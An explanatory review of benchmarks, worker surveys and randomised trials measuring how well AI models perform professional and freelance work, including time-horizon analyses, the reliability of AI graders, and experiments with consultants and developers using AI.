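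Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch also disappears on other tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they found it weak at software engineering. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few kinds of work. Focusing on that work is a reasonable way to track the most capable models, but it makes GDPx less informative about occupations in general, since the test leaves out whole industries such as government and real estate.

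### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had already paid for, all from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

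At the launch, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026: 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. If all 240 projects counted, 15.8 percent is 38 projects, compared with six at the launch. Even the best agent's work often falls short. For one project, agents had to redesign a client's engagement ring around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude and a client would not have accepted it.

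Some of this rise reflects more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work needed. The agents in the newer results had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes can't explain all of the rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only about 4 percent after the test's developers had allowed more time and software.

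The new results also show why human judges matter. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it gave earlier models the same overall pass rate as people did, 3.3 percent. On the newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at it, which AI agents still do badly. GDPval's automated grader also diverged from human judgement, agreeing with the experts 66 percent of the time and less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which suggests that models rate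 output like their own more highly.

### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

Only one of the two tests supports the expectation that AI does short tasks more reliably than long ones. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. The Center for AI Safety interprets the Remote Labor Index result as support for the jagged frontier. The models still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

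This fits the pattern in the studies of test questions, where difficulty for people matched difficulty for machines more closely within one kind of task than across kinds. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, so a longer task tends to involve more of the same work. The freelance projects range from music to architecture to web design, and the differences between these fields may outweigh the effect of length. The flat line is weak evidence on its own, because even the best model succeeded on only a few dozen projects, which leaves few successes in each group of similar length, and the freelancers reported their own hours. If the long projects happen to be in fields where AI is strong, that could also hide an effect of length.

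### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compared these two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
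| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | Much that is irrelevant | Only what the task needs |
| Standard | Experts compare with a professional's work | An AI model checks a list of facts | Experts compare with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't be the main reason for the gap. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its score is well below GDPval's. The freelance projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. As a rough calculation, if each project were simply four GDPval tasks in a row, each with an independent 74 percent chance of success, the agent would complete about 30 percent of the projects, far more than the actual 4 percent.

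The kind of output probably matters more. Most of the freelance projects need video, 3D models or images, because the developers chose projects whose results a judge could see or hear. Models are weaker with these than with text, and the agents often had to use substitutes for the programs that professionals prefer. One project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore good evidence of how AI compares with designers and animators, but not with accountants.

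How clearly the work is defined can't explain the whole difference, because the freelance projects are fairly well defined too. They come with a brief and the necessary files, as GDPval's tasks do, and Brand and Burnham consider this more natural for freelancers, who know little about a client's business anyway. The effect of a clear definition is easier to see in the other tests. In APEX-Agents the useful documents sit among files from unrelated projects, as they might on an office computer, and the best model scored 30 percent. The unrelated files can't be the only reason for the low score, because the test's developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather its own context, and the models did worst on the open-ended ones.

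Experts rated 89 percent of the requests in GDPval as well specified. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The occupations and subject matter stayed the same, so the drop shows how much of the original score depended on a careful brief. GPT-5 is now an old model, and stronger ones may cope better with vague requests.

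At work, somebody has to write that brief, which may take a lawyer several conversations with the client. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with perfect scores on these tests would change how people work more than it would replace them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, a shift they compare to what coding agents have done to programming. The tests can't confirm this forecast because none of them includes a person working with the AI.

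## Workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of tasks

Published scores from tests that compare AI output with a professional's work cover a few hundred tasks at most, too few to compare hundreds of occupations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covered many more tasks by instead asking workers whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without changes. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 such ratings on 6,648 of the tasks that O*NET lists.

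### How the survey worked

GPT-4 screened 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 where it estimated that a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task, with all the information needed to complete them. In one, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a worker must write out three bills for a table of five, with half-price appetizers, separate taxes on food and alcohol, and a gift card. In another, a training specialist must design a nine-month programme for future leaders at a manufacturing firm. Raters judged that the bills would take a person about five minutes and the programme about a week.

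The answers, each limited to 700 words, came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters were people in the United States who reported at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that an example was realistic and typical of the task, then rated answers from five different models without knowing that AI had written them. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

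Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer is not useful, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. One answer to the restaurant example put a shared $6 plate of calamari on two of the bills at full price, and the rater marked it down for factual errors.

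Mertens and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as a success and treated it as a sign that AI could automate the task. The models succeeded 60 percent of the time by this standard. They reached the level of an average worker 49.7 percent of the time and exceeded it 27 percent of the time. About nine in ten answers scored at least 4, so many of the failures could still have helped a worker willing to edit them.

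### How success changes with task duration

The main result is a curve relating success to the time a person would need. It uses log-odds, which take two steps to work out. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60 percent success rate means odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, about 0.41. Statisticians use this scale because a straight line on it never predicts a chance below zero or above 100 percent. The fitted line is

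log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(*T*)

where *T* is the task duration in minutes. Making a task ten times longer adds 1 to log₁₀(*T*) and so takes 0.27 off the log-odds. Starting from 60 percent, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.14, which is a success rate of about 53.4 percent. A tenfold longer task therefore costs about 6.6 percentage points. By the same formula, the models succeed on about 63 percent of one-hour tasks and 57 percent of ten-hour tasks.

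Task duration is thus a very weak guide to whether a particular answer will be good enough. A common measure of fit for such curves, which is 0 when the predictor is no help, was only 0.005. The relationship looks much tighter after averaging. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the ratings into ten bands of duration, a straight line through the band averages explained 91 percent of the variation between them, compared with 37 percent when they used a hundred narrower bands.

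### Rising tides and crashing waves

Mertens and colleagues use the curve to choose between two accounts of how AI improves. If success falls steeply with task duration, each better model can do a new band of tasks, and workers who do those tasks see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in a short time. They call this a "crashing wave". If the curve is nearly flat, a better model improves success by a similar amount on short and long tasks, which they call a "rising tide".

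The data fit the rising tide pattern, since leading models released in 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. The slopes of success against task length were −0.28 and −0.27. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in summer 2025. Large models, however, beat small ones mainly on short tasks.

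If the trend continues, leading models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. Their equation for leading models gives a success rate of about 80 percent in late 2026 on tasks that take an hour and a half, but this is an extrapolation, because the newest models in the survey are more than a year old.

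The rising tide is good evidence against sudden leaps on tasks of a given length, but weaker evidence against a jagged frontier. An average success rate of 60 percent could mean that AI has a 60 percent chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the other four. The second case would be an extremely jagged frontier. The average could also rise smoothly from year to year while individual tasks flipped from failure to success.

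Repeated attempts at the same task can separate these cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reports such attempts. GPT-5's results were very uneven on software tasks that take an expert a similar amount of time, between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT survey can't show whether results on office tasks vary in this way, because it collected one or two examples per task and a single rating of each answer.

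The nearly flat curve also supports part of the case for jaggedness. In the MIT survey, AI's success rate barely drops as tasks get longer, which suggests that the time a task takes is not a good measure of how hard it is for AI. The Remote Labor Index also shows a flat line, but win rates on GDPval fell steadily with task length.

### The steeper curve for software

The expectation that AI's success rate falls sharply as tasks get longer comes largely from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks. These ranged from spotting which of four files is a shell script, which takes seconds, to machine-learning projects that take eight hours or more. They paid skilled programmers to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program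 scored the results.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve like the MIT one and used it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its "50 percent time horizon". Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the AI spends, which is usually much less. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The latest model METR listed was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. By then, METR could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

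Mertens and colleagues applied their own analysis to METR's data and found that the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for every tenfold increase in task length, a slope four times as steep as in their MIT survey. At that rate, a tenfold longer task cuts a 60 percent success rate to about 34 percent, compared with 53 percent in the MIT survey. The drop is steeper for a single model. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, which implies a fall of about 2 in the log-odds for every tenfold increase in length. In the MIT data, by contrast, the curves for single models were generally no steeper than the curve for all models combined.

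The difference in slope also makes time horizons from the two studies hard to compare. The MIT survey's curve is so flat that a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate doubles the horizon. This helps explain why its horizon doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in METR's study. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in the success rate.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. METR's shortest tasks take seconds and have no equivalent in O*NET, but leaving them out only reduced METR's slope to −0.99. Errors in the time estimates could also flatten the MIT curve, because the MIT raters estimated how long tasks take, while METR timed most of its programmers. In a simulation, the typical error would have had to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which they consider implausible.

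METR's own experience makes large errors in the time estimates a little easier to believe. On some of its internal software work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. But such errors flatten the curve only if they vary between raters or tasks. If every estimate were five times too high, the curve would move sideways and keep its slope. These errors probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

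Errors in the ratings could have the same effect. Suppose raters are wrong a quarter of the time, at random. If true success fell from 80 percent on short tasks to 40 percent on long ones, the ratings would show a fall from 65 to 45 percent, half the true drop. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise in the ratings biases their results much, but they have only one rating per answer, so they can't measure the noise directly.

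Mertens and colleagues consider the kind of work a more important explanation. METR's tasks have definite right answers and often consist of steps that depend on each other, so one early mistake can ruin the whole program, whereas a training plan with one weak section may still be good enough to use. They describe a task as a chain of steps that the AI must complete without a fatal error. Success falls steeply with duration if longer tasks have much longer chains, and otherwise hardly falls. METR's results outside software fit this explanation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that when METR repeated the analysis on tasks that involve understanding videos, the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI success.

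How the MIT survey presented its tasks probably matters too. A specialist who needs a week to design a leadership programme might spend much of it finding out about the budget, the union's position and staff turnover. The survey's prompt supplied all of this, and the AI only had to write up to 700 words. Long tasks may therefore have been much shorter for the AI than the raters' estimates suggest. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have hurt the models on long tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter. But 84 percent of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit seems to have rarely mattered.

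Even for software, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the successes and failures of 26 AI models to estimate the difficulty of 228 METR tasks, then compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with duration over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Duration is probably a worse measure outside software. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that methods for estimating human time become more fragile as tests grow more varied and open-ended, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI.

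### Job families and pay

Success differed more between job families than between short and long tasks. The table lists eleven of the 22 families in order of success and marks the seven with the highest median pay in US wage statistics.

| Job family | One of the seven best paid? | Success rate | Average task duration (hours) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Yes | 49.8% | 10.1 | 600 |
| Life, physical and social science | Yes | 54.8% | 16.3 | 3,750 |
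| Architecture and engineering | Yes | 55.1% | 21.3 | 2,725 |
| Computer and mathematical | Yes | 55.6% | 20.2 | 5,755 |
| Business and financial operations | Yes | 55.6% | 13.7 | 5,925 |
| Management | Yes | 56.0% | 16.8 | 6,510 |
| Office and administrative support | No | 63.9% | 3.2 | 5,680 |
| Food preparation and serving | No | 64.8% | 2.4 | 1,275 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | Yes | 64.9% | 3.8 | 5,235 |
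| Healthcare support | No | 68.0% | 1.3 | 1,060 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | No | 69.0% | 5.1 | 920 |

Six of the seven best-paid job families have the lowest success rates. The exception is healthcare practitioners, which includes doctors and nurses. Taken at face value, the table suggests that AI does the work of mechanics better than the work of managers or lawyers, which would fit the old expectation that machines threaten low-paid work most.

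Task length explains only a little of the gaps between occupations. Management tasks took people about three times as long on average as installation and repair tasks, and on the fitted curve that difference accounts for roughly 3 of the 13 percentage points between them. The gap between Legal and Installation, Maintenance and Repair is also too large to be chance. Each rater scored five answers, so the 600 legal ratings come from only about 120 examples, but even if each rater's five scores counted as one, the gap would be more than three times its standard error.

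The pattern arises mainly because the survey left out most hands-on work. Mechanics spend most of their time inspecting, dismantling and repairing machines, but GPT-4 screened out tasks where a text model would save little time, and GPT-5 then rejected examples that called for anything except written output. This left only the paperwork in a mechanic's job, such as writing up a repair. The 69 percent success rate applies to that paperwork and provides almost no information about how well AI handles repairs.

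If, hypothetically, a tenth of a mechanic's work and four fifths of a manager's could be done in writing from a self-contained brief, then at the survey's success rates AI would produce acceptable output for about 7 percent of the mechanic's work and 45 percent of the manager's. This reverses the ranking by success rate, which is higher for the mechanic, because the success rate doesn't account for the share of the work that is in scope.

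Raters in different fields may also have applied different standards. GPT-5 wrote each example to suit the usual training for the occupation, and managers will probably accept lower quality in a maintenance record than in a legal memo. The survey can't show whether a low score for legal work means that AI writes worse memos than records or that lawyers and paralegals are stricter judges.

The effect of duration also varied between families. In about half of them, longer tasks had clearly lower success rates, with slopes from −0.14 to −0.39, the steepest being in personal care and service. In the other half, including Legal, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The legal estimate of 0.07 is so uncertain that it is compatible with the slope of −0.27 for all families together, so it does not show that AI handles long legal tasks as well as short ones.

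### AI graders and occupation rankings

Collecting tens of thousands of ratings from workers is expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models as graders. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested how well this works on the MIT survey, which they had helped to run. They had 33 AI graders score answers that workers had already rated. The graders were built from six model families, with various prompts and kinds of training.

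The AI graders could somewhat distinguish better answers from worse ones. When a worker had given two answers to the same example different scores, the typical AI grader agreed with the worker about which was better 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best full set of scores agreed 66 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 64 percent for a simple statistical formula that was trained on workers' ratings and used only the words in each answer.

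The AI graders did much worse at deciding how many answers were acceptable. On the same 4,501 answers, workers accepted 61.1 percent, while the AI graders accepted from 3.0 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9 percent (Llama 3.3, which gave nearly everything an 8). Lyu and Thompson give the example of a paralegal who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An AI grader that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order, but the paralegal would accept three summaries and the AI none.

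AI scores can match workers' ratings on average and still be little help in predicting whether a worker would accept a particular answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points higher than workers did on average, but its scores clustered near the cutoff for acceptance, and it rated 78.4 percent of the answers acceptable. Lyu and Thompson also adjusted the AI scores to match workers' ratings. This removed the average error, but the adjusted scores still accounted for at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings.

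Conclusions about occupations depend heavily on who grades the answers. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7 percent of the 307 occupations that had enough ratings. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a grader, did so in only one. Among the 32 graders that scored nearly all the answers, the one closest to the workers still disagreed with them on 30.6 percent of occupations. Calling every occupation acceptable would have produced disagreement on 31.3 percent. Many exposure scores also depend on AI models' judgements, so the same concern applies to them.

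Lyu and Thompson use the workers' ratings as a point of comparison but don't assume they are correct. A strict AI grader might be right where a lenient worker is wrong. The raters reported their own experience, which was as little as six months for some, and none had to use the answers at work. Epoch AI's graders judged output by the standard the organisation sets for its employees and found that recent models fell short on every task. The 60 percent success rate is therefore the share of answers that paid online raters accept, and an employer relying on the work might accept fewer.

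The workers' ratings are also too noisy to rank occupations. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split each occupation's raters into two random groups and compared the groups' average scores. If the averages were dependable, occupations that scored high in one group would score high in the other. After the standard correction for using only half the raters at a time, the reliability of the occupation averages was 0.093, on a scale where 0 is noise and 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was 0.065 for individual tasks but 0.731 for job families.

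The reliability of 0.093 comes from the tenth of the ratings that Lyu and Thompson set aside for testing, where the typical occupation had only two task examples. The full data have four or five times as many ratings per occupation, which by the same statistical formula would raise the reliability to about a third. That is still far too low for a list of the most and least automatable occupations, because the list would mostly reflect which tasks and raters happened to be in the sample.

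Reliability can also be low because occupations differ little, which would fit the rising tide. Job families, whose averages are more dependable, account for only 2.7 percent of the variation in workers' ratings. Broad contrasts, such as that between Legal and Installation, Maintenance and Repair, are probably real within the limits of what the survey tested. But the five families that follow Legal in the table have success rates within about a percentage point of each other, so their order means little. To find out how much of the noise comes from the raters, researchers would need several workers to rate the same answer.

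## Experiments in which workers use AI

The raters in the MIT survey only scored AI's answers. To learn whether AI improves people's own work, researchers give AI to some workers at random, withhold it from others, and compare the results.

### The consultants' experiment

In May and June 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's non-managerial consultants, and gave each one of two assignments. One group of 385 developed a new product for a fictional shoe company, a task the researchers expected to suit GPT-4. The other 373 advised the head of a fictional retailer on strategy, a task the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong.

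Every consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave a baseline score. The experiment then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. Consultants who made an honest effort earned credit towards their annual bonus, except those in the bottom 5 percent, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20 percent.

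| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Strategy case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Strategy case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Strategy case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

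The shoe project had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. Consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more of them, a rise of about ten percentage points, and worked 25.1 percent faster. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by how soon people reached the last task.

Three business students graded each answer without knowing who had used AI, and rated the AI groups' work about 32 percent higher on average. Early accounts of the experiment put the gain at 40 percent. The size of the gain depends on the grader. Product-design students who regraded all 18 tasks found a slightly larger gain, but when design students judged only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gain was 12 to 14 percent. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gain was only 17 to 19 percent, because it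 gave the consultants without AI much higher marks than people did.

### How the researchers built a task that GPT-4 would fail

The strategy case began as one that the firm uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to recommend which of three brands the chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details.

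The researchers tested and revised both assignments several times to make sure they fell on the intended sides of the frontier. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that GPT-4 was so capable that it was hard to find a task it would fail. They settled on one that exploited its blind spots and led it to give a wrong but convincing answer.

According to the published abstract, consultants with AI were 19 percent less likely to be right, but 19 is the gap in percentage points. The two AI groups together were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for consultants without AI, so they were about 23 percent less likely to be right. The share of correct recommendations fell by 13.9 points with GPT-4 alone and by 24.5 points with GPT-4 and the overview.

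Most consultants with AI still got the case right. If everyone who followed GPT-4's advice was wrong, and everyone else did as well as the consultants without AI, then about 16 percent of the GPT-4 group and 29 percent of the overview group followed the advice. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the errors to this kind of over-reliance, since the consultants knew how to do the task.

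The overview helped a little on the shoe project and seems to have hurt performance on the strategy case, perhaps by making people trust GPT-4 more. The evidence of harm is weak, because there would be about an 8 percent chance of a gap that large between the two AI groups on the case if the overview had no effect. But the overview didn't teach consultants to recognise where GPT-4 would fail.

AI also made mistakes harder to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer judged how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, and they gave the AI groups higher marks even when the recommended brand was wrong.

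Mollick describes two styles among consultants who did well on both kinds of work. "Centaurs" did the parts they were best at and gave the rest to the AI, while "cyborgs" worked back and forth with it on every part. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that both groups navigated the frontier better than passive users did. But the consultants chose their own styles, so the better consultants may simply have preferred these two.

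### Why one case does not map the frontier

Because the researchers chose the strategy case so that GPT-4 would fail at it, the experiment shows that tasks GPT-4 fails at exist but not how common they are. To estimate that, they would need to draw tasks at random from the consultants' normal work and count how many went badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task of this kind is a limitation.

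Whether the case falls inside or outside the frontier also depends on the measure. AI made the consultants faster and more persuasive, which puts the case inside. It falls outside only when judged by correctness, which could be measured because the case had a right answer. The shoe tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of correctness there. For example, a marketing plan that reads well could still rest on a mistaken view of the market.

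The two assignments also differed in subject, length and grading method. The researchers designed them to be about equally complex, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results. But no participant did both, so the experiment can't show how the same person would perform on each.

The frontier has also moved since 2023. Mollick wrote in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that very hard mathematics had recently come within AI's abilities, while fairly simple visual puzzles had not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed expert performance on many well-defined tasks, but that people keep an advantage in long projects, new kinds of problem and physical work. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile would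 describe the frontier much better than any single task, though it would need updating with each new model.

### When users cannot tell where a tool is reliable

The consultants' main difficulty was that they did not know they should do the strategy case without GPT-4. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats jaggedness as an information problem. A user may know how good a model is on average, but needs to know how reliable it is on the task at hand.

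Suppose a paralegal has 100 tasks in a month. AI is right 95 percent of the time on half of them and 50 percent of the time on the other half, an average of 72.5 percent. Using a correct answer saves 30 minutes, and a wrong answer that the paralegal misses takes 120 minutes to fix. With these invented figures, AI is worth using on a task only if it is right at least 80 percent of the time.

On each reliable task, AI saves an average of 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 120, or 22.5 minutes. On each unreliable task, it saves 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 120, which is a loss of 45 minutes. If the paralegal can't tell the tasks apart and uses AI for everything, she loses 1,125 minutes over the month, nearly 19 hours, so she would do better not to use it. If she can tell them apart, she uses AI only for the reliable half and saves 1,125 minutes. A tool that was 72.5 percent reliable on every task would have the same average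 score, but she would lose an average of 11.25 minutes each time she used it, so it wouldn't help her even if she could tell the tasks apart.

Now suppose that, with a new model, reliability rises to 70 percent on the half of the tasks where AI is weaker. Average reliability becomes 82.5 percent, and using AI for everything saves her 375 minutes. But she still loses 15 minutes on each task in the weaker half, and would save three times as much in total by doing those tasks herself.

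Gans makes the same point with a mathematical model. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers only at scattered points. Between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. The true answer wanders unpredictably in between (Gans uses Brownian motion, a standard model of random movement), so the estimate gets less reliable further from a known point. For a task at position *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

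(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length *L*, it is *L* / 6.

Wide gaps between known points contain more tasks than narrow ones, so users encounter wide gaps more often than their share of all gaps would imply. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a person crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who feels safe only on spans shorter than six metres should therefore refuse to cross, even though the average span is shorter than that. When known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

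A user who can't see the gaps in an AI's ability will adopt it only if its average error across all tasks is below the level they can tolerate. They can tolerate less error when mistakes do serious harm, and more when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can see the gaps applies the same test to each task separately and always finds some worth giving to the AI. When a user who can't see the gaps would just break even, Gans's formula implies that a user who can would get about a third of the value of a flawless tool.

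More knowledge shrinks every gap in what an AI knows but doesn't make the gaps equal. If a bridge has equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans and engineers halve them all, people crossing it still cover 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as average scores improve. Knowing where the AI is reliable is very valuable when it is poor on average, but less so once it is good enough to use for everything. Users can also learn from experience where it works, but this is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

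The model is theoretical, and Gans doesn't fit it to data. Its result about scaling assumes that new knowledge arrives at random, but developers can aim training at known weaknesses, which would make the gaps more even. The doubling of the typical gap also matters only if a benchmark counts wide and narrow gaps equally. A test that samples tasks as often as workers meet them would already reflect the wide gaps. Gans's central argument still holds despite these objections, because a consultant couldn't tell from such a test whether a particular case was in a wide gap.

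### Support agents and writers

Two early studies in other occupations found gains without the losses seen in the strategy case. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company phased in an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour than those who did not yet have it, though this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. Novices and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents gained little.

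Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised experiment with 453 college-educated professionals who wrote documents such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. Access to ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

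Some of the support agents' gain seems to have come from learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that when the assistant was down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it.

Both studies tested tools that are now several generations old, and the work suited those tools. Support agents answer many versions of the same questions, and a tool that draws on earlier conversations can pass a good agent's answers to a new one. The writing tasks needed no private files or unwritten background. Neither study included a task picked because AI would get it wrong, so neither could have found, as the consultants' experiment did, that workers using AI did worse on such a task.

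### Software developers

Several early trials found that AI also made programmers faster. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a small web server 56 percent faster. In three field experiments at large companies, developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted that such results applied to experienced developers' normal work. The web server resembled code that was probably common in the models' training data, and AI can raise the number of completed tasks if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

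METR's trial fixed the tasks in advance. Sixteen developers listed 246 real bug fixes and improvements to open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the tasks took two hours on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude models from early 2025.

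The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists forecast a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take them longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how much AI would help, much as the consultants did.

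Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the projects, such as which odd-looking line of code was needed to keep old data working. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of tasks than on unfamiliar ones, although the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

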